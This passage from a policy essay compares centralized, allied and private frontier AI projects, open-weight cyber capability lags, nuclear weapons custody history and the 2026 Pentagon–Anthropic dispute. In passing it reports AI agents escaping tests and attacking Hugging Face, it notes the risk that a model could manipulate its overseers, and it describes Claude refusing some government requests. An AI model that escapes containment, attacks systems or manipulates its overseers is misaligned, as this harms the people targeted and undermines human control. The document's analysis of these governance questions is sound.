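Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies pool their frontier training in a partnership with private companies. He expects the computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would leave only the largest companies, governments or an alliance able to build them. He ranks the three kinds of project on seven criteria, with 1 as the best:

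| Criterion | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race with rivals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one author's judgments, and he doesn't claim to settle the debate. But the national column shows a problem with citing the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in favour of a purely American project. The consultants wanted common ownership to remove rivalry between nations. A national AI project would end the race among American companies but could easily speed up the race with China. An allied project has the same problem to a lesser degree, which is why Belfield's last step is agreements with adversaries.

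Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make a US government AGI project safer, but takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She thinks a single project would have one clear advantage over private development. It could set one list of danger thresholds without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it.

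Under her plan, any technical employee could have a training run halted at once. The request would go to one designated person, whom the project would keep away from the model so that the model couldn't manipulate them. The employee's team might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Similarly, any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop it. The US president could also order an immediate halt to training.

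The technical teams would need a supermajority of a civilian board of experts to approve each step. They would present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low) before training began, after the first stage of training, before internal deployment, and whenever they wanted to give the model access to more systems. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for much more advanced models, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

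Other parts of the plan separate tasks within the project, as the Columbia board recommended for NASA. One team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and others would manage the risk. An internal audit team would look for failures in the safety methods. It could also hear complaints from employees, who could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. The plan would keep building and control in one project, but the builders would no longer approve their own work.

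### Who could refuse the project

The main objection is that a single project would put too much power in the same hands. If an AI company wants to release a dangerous model, the government may disagree. If the government builds the model, its leaders develop it, are its most powerful users and oversee the control body. They could use the model against foreign rivals, or against their own opponents and courts. Belfield accepts that a national project would concentrate power significantly and that its owners could misuse it to undermine democracy. Hastings-Woodhouse wants response plans for "internal power grabs", but leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her scope.

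Her board is the best answer in either proposal, because an act of Congress would give it the power to refuse. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, as with two nuclear safety bodies she uses as models. One of these, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can only make recommendations about US weapons plants, and the Energy Department may reject them, but her board could block a training run. However, it would judge only technical safety, so it would have no grounds to object if the president wanted to use a reliable model to spy on political opponents.

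The board would also have to resist the president who had launched the project. If he could dismiss its members, he could replace those who voted no. Sunstein's doubts about independent agencies under current US constitutional law apply here too. Congress could at least give the board its own budget and require it to report every refusal to a bipartisan committee. Secrecy would make this oversight harder, since few members of Congress could see the evidence or get independent advice on it.

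Belfield relies on the partners in an allied project to restrain it. The governments and companies funding it would expect to be informed and heard, and they could withdraw if most of them disliked its direction. Some would have leverage because a Dutch company makes essential chipmaking machines and a Taiwanese one makes the most advanced chips. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions and admits that the East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

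The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a discouraging precedent. British and Canadian scientists contributed to it, and a wartime agreement with Britain provided for full collaboration after the war. In April 1946, as Wu recounts, Truman told the British that this covered only basic scientific information. The Atomic Energy Act then outlawed the cooperation they had expected. By then the Americans had the bomb and no longer needed British help, so a threat to withdraw would have had little effect. Partners in an AI project would likewise have most of their leverage before the model was finished.

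Barnard and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, which was to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles among nations. They doubted that a UN guard could stop a country from seizing the plants on its own soil, but if one country seized its share, the others would still have theirs. An allied AI project could copy this by giving every partner the model weights, but each copy would be another target for thieves, and each partner could then run the model without asking the rest. The project could instead encrypt the weights so that several governments each had to supply a key before anyone could run them. That would give each of those governments a veto, as long as nobody copied the weights while they were unlocked.

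## The case against any single controller

Shared keys also can't stop a rival from training an equal model elsewhere. People who hold the fifth position think such a rival, or a thief, will nearly always turn up. A control body would then bind only the developers who obey it, while everybody else got the same capability without the safeguards. The White House's voluntary reviews already have this gap, because they cover certain closed frontier models but reportedly leave out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Opponents of a single controller would rather protect likely targets, such as hospital networks, and let many people hold the technology so that defenders have it too.

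### Plutonium and model weights

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the control of nuclear materials as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members hold something that nobody else can get without them. For a bomb, that is plutonium or enriched uranium. Model weights differ from plutonium on most points that matter to a controller:

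| | Plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A country needs a reactor to make it and a special plant to separate it from spent fuel | Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer |
| Detectability | It gives off radiation, and the plants are large | A trillion numbers at one byte each fit on a portable drive |
| Copying | Every bomb needs several kilograms of its own | A copy costs almost nothing, and the owner still has the original |
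| Reversing a release | Inspectors can account for the material and remove it | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Holders | Nine countries have nuclear weapons | One company before publication, anyone afterwards |

AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, while almost any business can use AI. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a model's strategic value depends on how well it performs, so a criminal can do a lot with one that is several months out of date. But this also makes restraint easier, because a country that holds a model back for a few months loses some performance, a much smaller disadvantage than lacking the bomb.

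Much of the table changes once a developer publishes a model's weights. Until then, the developer can offer the harmless uses and withhold the rest, as OpenAI did when Astra's ordinary safeguards blocked nearly all requests for attack code. Klyman and Piliero doubt that anyone can draw a line between harmless and dangerous uses of AI. Such a line exists for nuclear power, since a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States has arrangements on roughly this basis with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero are right about published models, because anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to drop its guardrails, but their argument is less convincing for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

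Thieves can also end a developer's control. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which found that Soviet spies had undermined the project's security. Ord expects the key ideas of an AI project to leak at a similar rate even under the same precautions. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium before it could test a bomb, but someone who steals model weights has the finished product.

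### How far open models lag

A laboratory abroad can also reach the same capability by itself and publish it. Researchers estimate how soon this happens by taking a new open-weight model, finding the closed model with similar test scores, and counting the months between their release dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and UK AISI have published these estimates:

| Published | Who measured | What they tested | Lag |
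|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber skills, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber skills, two open models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber skills, the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

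The July figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the October 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. UK AISI's lower figure is based on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these tasks as closed models from February. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it only matched a model from the previous November. The two bodies use different tests, so the rise from July to October doesn't show that the gap widened.

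The estimates could be wrong in either direction. UK AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models because it didn't tune its setup to them. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight.

Open models can also match frontier models on some skills but fail at the most dangerous ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert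 about 20 hours.

By November the difference looked smaller. Vals, an AI evaluation company, tested how well models could break into two simulated networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026), a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open model from DeepSeek met 73%. An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

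### What a refusal buys

If the United States refuses to let a closed model go on sale, it delays public access to that model's cyber skills only until an open model matches them. UK AISI estimates that lag at four to seven months, and Epoch's newer figure is six to seven.

Even in those months, the refusal prevents only part of the misuse, because the developer would have sold the model with safeguards and monitored its customers. It stops only the attacks that would have got past both. Once the open model is released, attackers have a version without safeguards, whatever the American regulator decided. A foreign company could shorten the delay by selling an equally capable closed model in March. The delay might be longer if open developers rely on distillation (training on the outputs of closed models), because they can't query the blocked model.

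The release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview roughly fits this estimate. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners. Lambert (2026), who generally defends open models, judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since crossed the same threshold. Its weights were public by about mid-September, some five months after the Mythos announcement. Epoch's comparison suggests that GLM-5.3 may fall slightly short of Mythos. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* had estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, so even an unusually large lead seems to have shrunk quickly.

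The lag matters less for accidents. If a developer's agents are about to break out of a test, an order to stop the test prevents that, regardless of what a foreign laboratory publishes later.

### Defending the targets

This camp wants governments to spend their effort on defence, since a delay of a few months protects nobody by itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, their main answer to catastrophic risk.

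The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that non-proliferation depends on one chokepoint. A discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it at once, and a society that had relied on it would have few other protections. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce permanently would also need ever wider powers. It would have to license releases and restrict open weights, and it might end up deciding which AI research people could publish.

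Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a warning. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released it. Courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Their other precedent is automated tools that find software flaws. These tools have outperformed human experts for years. Anyone can download them, but defenders gained the most because they have deeper access to their own systems.

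Proposed defenses against cyberattacks include rewarding people who report flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and using AI to test those systems before criminals attack them. For biological attacks, the proposals are to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work wherever the attacker's model came from, and they also help against attackers who use no AI.

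Some evidence suggests that defenders can use a head start. According to a paper described by Mediafax, 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison group of Chinese technology firms. The gain falls to about 40% when they are compared with 26 large firms outside China, and Anthropic chose the 13, so the smaller figure is safer to use. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and preparing patches for 948 potential flaws, or about $1,300 per flaw.

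Attacks are just as cheap. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model used them to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix has to reach every computer because an attacker needs only one that hasn't been updated, and hospitals are often late to update theirs.

The first large test came in October, with a wave of critical flaws in widely used software that became known as "Black October". Lambert had argued shortly before that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have accelerated existing trouble without causing a disaster. At the end of the month he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. Emergency teams were strained, though the worst problems had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products. A few weeks without a disaster is mild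 evidence of resilience to software flaws, but it isn't evidence of resilience to an epidemic, for which nobody can send out a patch overnight.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has a political problem. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is bad at providing any of them. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that limiting access may help for a short time, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their disagreement with supporters of licensing is therefore smaller than it looks from the slogans. Both could agree to hold a model back for five months while hospitals repair their systems, but Kapoor and Narayanan would not rely on holding it back for longer.

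### Keeping the technology in many hands

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, makes a more political case. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave Amodei in control. LeCun compared this to the Ottoman Empire keeping out the printing press to protect its dogma. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries that developers lose all control of dangerous ones.

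LeCun also thinks the danger is much smaller than Amodei does. Forlini (2026) interviewed him about the summer's escapes for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued in Seoul on 12 October that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system that can dominate humanity will suddenly appear. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He may be right about extinction, but a model could shut down a hospital without dominating humanity. Jets are also an odd example for an opponent of control, since a regulator has to approve their design. Horowitz and Kahn likewise name the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the market, among their preferred models. Their article is a good argument against copying the nuclear regime,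 but a weaker one against a national regulator that can refuse approval.

The best evidence against a single controller comes from Hugging Face, which used the open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A victim that can run its own model doesn't have to wait for a company's permission. Some security researchers similarly complain that the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier leave them worse off than attackers with unguarded open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a defence against one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face, a technology company, has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, but few hospitals do.

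### Controlling the chips

Supporters of control answer that somebody has to train an open model before anyone can copy it, and training leaves traces. A frontier data centre can draw as much power as a city and is visible in satellite images. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could also record who buys them, require data centres to report large training runs, and cut off the chip supply of those that refuse.

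Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this would hold. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips to China, and export controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. Better design also reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi K2.5 would fall below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A controller that counted chips would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each time it would have to monitor more developers and smaller data centres that are harder to spot.

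Chip controls can delay the next open model, but they can't remove one that has already been released. They would still help if they extended the time before the next release from five months to ten, because defenders would have twice as long to repair their systems.

There are also fewer governments to persuade than people who download models. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all Chinese, and Klyman and Piliero put the American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at more than two-thirds. An American refusal doesn't bind those three companies, but a parallel Chinese rule on publishing weights would. Klyman and Piliero suggest starting with something easier, in which Washington and Beijing could notify each other of large training runs. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union warned each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres.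 A joint limit on publication would be harder to negotiate. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an advantage in stopping others. China would have to decide that powerful open models threatened its own hospitals and banks more than they helped its companies compete.

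## Whether separate control survives pressure from the user

Most of the positions so far depend on a control body that can keep refusing people who badly want to use the technology. The United States tried this with its first nuclear weapons. From January 1947, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which also developed nuclear power, held the country's atomic bombs, and the armed forces could get them only on the president's order. By 1967, the military held every finished weapon.

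The most detailed account is the declassified *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). That office was part of the winning side, but the history also sets out the Commission's arguments and quotes many of the original documents.

### Truman's refusal in 1948

The Army ran the bomb programme during the war, and the first bill to set up a peacetime successor would have let serving officers help run it. The scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill. General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge, unintentionally helped them by refusing to give Congress classified information about the bomb, according to the Arms Control Association.

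The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made five civilian commissioners responsible for developing, making and keeping atomic weapons. David Lilienthal, who had just led the group that proposed international ownership, became the first chairman. But the Act also let the president direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it, and he didn't need consent from the Commission or Congress.

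At first the United States had little to deliver. When Lilienthal briefed President Truman in April 1947, it had about 13 bombs, all unassembled, and no competent team ready to assemble one.

The two sides argued their cases in New Mexico in May 1948. General Kenneth Nichols, speaking for the services, wanted the bombs available at once in an emergency and under a single military command. He also thought crews couldn't rely on a weapon they had never handled, assembled or repaired. In a later memorandum he warned that if "two masters" controlled one function, something essential might go undone even if neither was careless.

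Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had opened the discussion the day before by arguing that the bombs were complicated and needed constant testing. He said that skilled civilians doing this work would also notice ways to improve the design, which he doubted soldiers could learn to do. There was also an underlying constitutional argument that civilians who answered directly to the president should control such a powerful weapon.

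On 24 June the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July the defence secretary, James Forrestal, formally asked him to transfer them to military custody. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. Forrestal recorded a blunter reason in his diary, which was that Truman didn't want some lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

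Political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the guardians*, calls this kind of arrangement assertive control: civilians keep physical custody of the weapons instead of trusting officers to wait for orders. The arrangement survived a serious crisis in 1948 only because Truman wanted to keep it.

### How the military got custody

The Commission lost its technical advantage within two years, as the services trained about 1,500 people to look after the bombs. By 1950, one storage site had 11 Commission employees and roughly 500 military personnel, and the military personnel guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under the Commission's supervision. Bradbury's argument no longer held, because the Commission had too few staff to do this work without them.

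The first transfers to the military for operations came during the Korean War. Bombs at that time had two parts, an outer assembly with conventional explosives and a nuclear core that the crew inserted before use. In the summer of 1950, Truman let the military store outer assemblies in Britain and on Guam, while the Commission kept the cores in the United States.

In the spring of 1951, Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, found out that the military chiefs had asked for cores as well. He called the White House, but Truman had already decided to send a small number by the time they met on 6 April. The cores reached Guam in late June. According to the custody history, at least one commissioner already thought that civilian custody was "an empty concept".

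In September 1952 Truman accepted the principle that the Defense Department should hold all atomic weapons stored abroad, and as many at home as military readiness required. But the acting secretary argued in the department's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons* that the armed forces needed custody of every completed weapon to be ready and flexible.

President Eisenhower tried a compromise in August 1955. The military would hold weapons of up to 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and the Commission would keep the larger ones, even those stored at military bases. The Commission therefore had to post civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships.

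The military chiefs had practical objections. If a crew loaded one of the larger bombs before the president authorised the transfer, they had to unload it to insert the core. A bomber that fled a threatened base without the core would have to land again before it could attack. A civilian on a warship might also reveal to spies what the ship was carrying.

The Atomic Energy Commission gave way and let military commanders act as its custodians, first on ships in 1956 and then at all bases in February 1957. A ship's captain guarded the bomb on the Commission's behalf and would also use it in war, so civilian custody of those weapons was only a formality. Eisenhower ended it in February 1959 by transferring all weapons at operational bases to the military.

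The stockpile had also grown enormously. The 1951 share in the table assumes that nine cores went to Guam, the number historians usually give.

| When | Finished weapons | Share in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | 56 | None |
| June 1951 | 438 | About 2% |
| January 1953 | About 1,000 | A few percent |
| February 1959 | About 12,000 | 82% |
| January 1961 | About 18,000 | About 90% |
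| July 1966 | About 30,000 | About 94% |
| March 1967 | About 31,000 | All |

A small civilian staff could look after a few dozen bombs at a handful of sites, but not thousands of weapons at hundreds of sites around the world. By 1966 the Commission held only about 1,800 weapons, all at military storage sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up, which would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

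### Keys without a doctrine

The Commission could withhold a weapon, but it had no written rules on when to do so. A definition of custody from May 1948 listed six tasks: accounting for the weapons, protecting, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for military training and for scientific study. None of these involved judging whether a particular attack was justified.

The rest of the government also had no official policy on when atomic weapons could be used or against what kinds of target. According to an article on CrimeReads, Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, asked who could order an atomic attack. In September 1948 the National Security Council left that decision to the president and declined to say in advance how he should make it.

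The custodians mainly practised handing weapons over quickly. After an exercise in 1955 exposed delays, Eisenhower approved a plan for the custodians to release every finished weapon as soon as one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency. From 1960 the order had to come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them, and include a code word to authenticate it. The custodians had grounds to refuse an order only if it was false.

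The Commission's leaders did have opinions. Lilienthal thought the military had not justified its request for many more bombs in 1949. Dean left his meeting with Truman believing the president would consult the Commission before using any bombs. But consultation is much weaker than a right to refuse, and Truman had just approved the transfer to Guam without asking Dean.

The Commission used its custody of the weapons most boldly in early 1961. Custody gave it enough power to make a new president reconsider an order, but not to refuse him. Four days before leaving office, Eisenhower had ordered the Commission to transfer more weapons to the military. In February its acting chairman told President Kennedy that it would wait so that he could review the order. The Commission worried about sending more weapons to Western Europe and about losing civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested. In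 May, Kennedy approved the transfer but excluded additional weapons for allied forces and asked for a substantial reserve in the national storage sites.

Custody was useful even without a doctrine. In the first years, the armed forces had no complete bombs, so no officer could start a nuclear war on his own. This protected the president's authority over the military. But the president could give orders to both the military and the custodian, so custody did not protect anyone from a bad decision by the president.

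### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one goal often undermine the other. A bomb on Guam with its core in New Mexico is hard to misuse, but an enemy might destroy it before the core arrives. The same bomb, complete and loaded on an aircraft, is ready within minutes, but its safety then depends on the crew's obedience, the guards and how well its design prevents a detonation in a crash.

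The armed forces would have to answer for a weapon that failed in war, and the Commission would have to answer for one that somebody stole or set off without permission. Nichols and Lilienthal could agree on most of the facts and still disagree about custody, because each gave more weight to the failure he would be blamed for.

New technology then made separate custody harder to maintain. In 1948 a bomb took so long to assemble that a formal handover added little delay. By the 1960s missiles had cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes. Designers had also begun to seal the core permanently inside the weapon, so a custodian could no longer keep it in a separate vault.

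The problem was hardest in Europe, where American weapons armed allied forces. Some allied aircraft stood ready to take off within 15 minutes with American bombs attached. US law required Americans to keep custody of the bombs, which in practice could mean an American soldier guarding the aircraft. Congressman Chet Holifield, acting chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, accepted that while the aircraft was on the ground, this was almost as good as guarding a bunker, but he thought the United States gave up possession once the aircraft took off.

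The Joint Committee could press the Defense Department on custody because the law required the department to keep it fully informed. The committee's work also drew public attention. Ramey recounts in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the morning after a secret session in February 1960, a New York newspaper ran a well-informed story, and Eisenhower discussed custody publicly that day. The department still failed to tell the committee about the new alert procedures before they took effect in July. After touring the European bases, members reported serious doubts about the procedures' legality and recommended coded locks for all the weapons in NATO Europe.

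### Kennedy's coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into or attached to a nuclear weapon. It blocks a step needed to arm the weapon until someone enters the right code. A crew can guard a complete bomb and load it onto an aircraft, but can't set it off without the code.

In April 1962, Kennedy ordered the Commission to develop the locks for weapons assigned to allied forces, and two months later he extended the policy to American forces in NATO. Under civilian custody, a person had to bring the core or hand over the bomb. With a lock, the military could hold the whole weapon while a higher authority kept the code and could send it across the Atlantic in seconds. The locks gave civilians much of the protection that custody had provided, with far less delay.

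The services had reasons to resist the locks. A lock was another part that could fail, and an attack might destroy the headquarters or radio links needed to send the unlocking code. Many officers also saw the locks as a sign of distrust. The Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, partly because a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio.

Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes for the locks on its Minuteman missiles set to a row of zeros until 1977, so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the Air Force, as the user of the missiles, had accepted the locks but made them useless. A coded lock gives control to whoever sets the code, so someone outside the armed forces has to check that the code is secret and that the lock works.

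The locks also don't limit the president. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* notes that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The locks stop officers from acting without the president, but they don't give anyone the right to refuse a lawful order.

### India's divided warheads

India has reportedly kept its nuclear weapons in parts held by different bodies, though the details are secret. In the usual account, the civilian atomic energy department holds the nuclear cores, the defence research organisation holds the rest of the warheads, and the armed forces hold the missiles and aircraft. They would assemble the weapons on the orders of a council led by the prime minister.

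This arrangement fits India's declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A country that plans only to retaliate can accept hours of delay if enough parts and people survive the attack. India's policy on use therefore made divided custody practical, an advantage the American Commission lacked.

But India has faced similar technical pressure. A missile submarine can't leave its warheads with a ministry on land and still retaliate at once. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks nuclear forces, noted in 2025 that India's newer missiles travel in sealed canisters and may be able to carry warheads in peacetime. Storing a missile with its warhead attached would end separate control of that weapon, even if responsibility remained formally divided.

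### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over limits on the military use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses".

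The talks failed. In February, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in early March the department formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. Contractors now had to certify that they weren't using its models in military work. Thubron reported in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic was apparently the first American company to receive such a label, which the government more often applies to foreign adversaries.

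The best argument for the department is that elected governments should decide how to defend the country. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can outlaw a type of weapon or surveillance, but nobody elects Anthropic's managers. If every supplier could set its own limits, a commander would have to know which software might refuse which order. Claude did refuse some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted material describing violence, according to the court record as described in PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to do more national security work, but kept the two limits.

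Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. A company can normally refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks dangerous, and the department can buy elsewhere. The label went much further than cancelling a contract, because it also restricted what other companies could use. "All lawful uses" is a weak safeguard where the law sets few limits, especially as the department's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful.

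This is another case of the always/never problem. The department feared that Claude wouldn't act on a lawful order, while Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong people, and an unreliable model could do either.

### Two courts and two laws

The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the supply chain risk label applied under one of them was unlawful. That law is aimed mainly at adversaries who might sabotage government systems. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that she found "unlawful retaliation". Lin thought the government wanted to "make a public example" of a company that had criticised it, and saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

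In Washington, a federal appeals court first refused to suspend the label imposed under the other law during the case. It considered Anthropic's likely losses mainly financial and gave more weight to military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

This second law covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work that the department considered authorised. The majority also attributed the exclusion to the contract terms Anthropic had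 refused, and so rejected the company's free speech claim.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading would still have let the department stop buying Claude. Under the majority's reading, a company that openly states its limits can face the same exclusion as one that hides a fault in its software. This gives other suppliers a strong reason not to set limits.

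Both rulings still stood at the end of September. The department could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while other federal agencies could still use it. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including further review.

### When there is no third body

In 1948 the armed forces and the Commission took their dispute to Truman, who outranked both and gave reasons for his decision. In 2026 the Defense Department was a party to the dispute and also issued the label. Anthropic had built the model and set the limits itself. The president had publicly taken the department's side before the first court ruled.

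The judges were independent, but they were asked to decide whether the label was legal, not whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets or how much surveillance Americans should accept. The department's 2012 directive, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and use, but those officials work for the department, which is the user.

Anthropic's limits resemble Kennedy's locks in that the company trains Claude to refuse some requests no matter who is using it. But the government decides who gets the code to a nuclear weapon, while a private company decides what Claude will refuse. The department can reasonably object to this, even if the label was an excessive response.

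Anthropic was also in a weaker position than the Commission, which was the armed forces' only supplier of atomic bombs in 1948. In 2026 the department could turn to Anthropic's competitors, so the company's refusal may have changed only whose model the military uses. One supplier's limits can't reliably protect the public if other suppliers will sell models for the same use.

A separate body could apply the same limits to every supplier. It could also test the models on classified tasks and tell commanders in advance what each one may do, which would resolve much of the department's worry about unexpected refusals. Congress would be the right body to set the limits. The strongest argument against Anthropic is that elected officials should decide, and members of Congress are elected but don't command the forces that want to use the model.

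The Atomic Energy Commission's history suggests how a law putting military AI under independent control could fail. The 1946 Act let the president transfer custody of nuclear weapons from the Commission to the military, and four presidents did so in stages, usually for sensible military reasons. To last longer, a law on military AI would have to state which uses are forbidden and require a vote of Congress to lift the ban. Presidents would probably object that this interfered with their command of the armed forces, and in wartime the courts might agree.

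## Whether an agency that promotes a technology can regulate it

While the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was losing custody of the bombs, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own reactors and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has since taken over safety regulation, says in its *History* that the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold the industry back.

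Promoting a technology and regulating it can support each other. A bad accident could have ruined the nuclear industry, so anyone who wanted the industry to grow had a reason to prevent one. But a delayed reactor sets a promoter back this year, while the accident may never happen, or may happen under a successor.

### A permit before the answers

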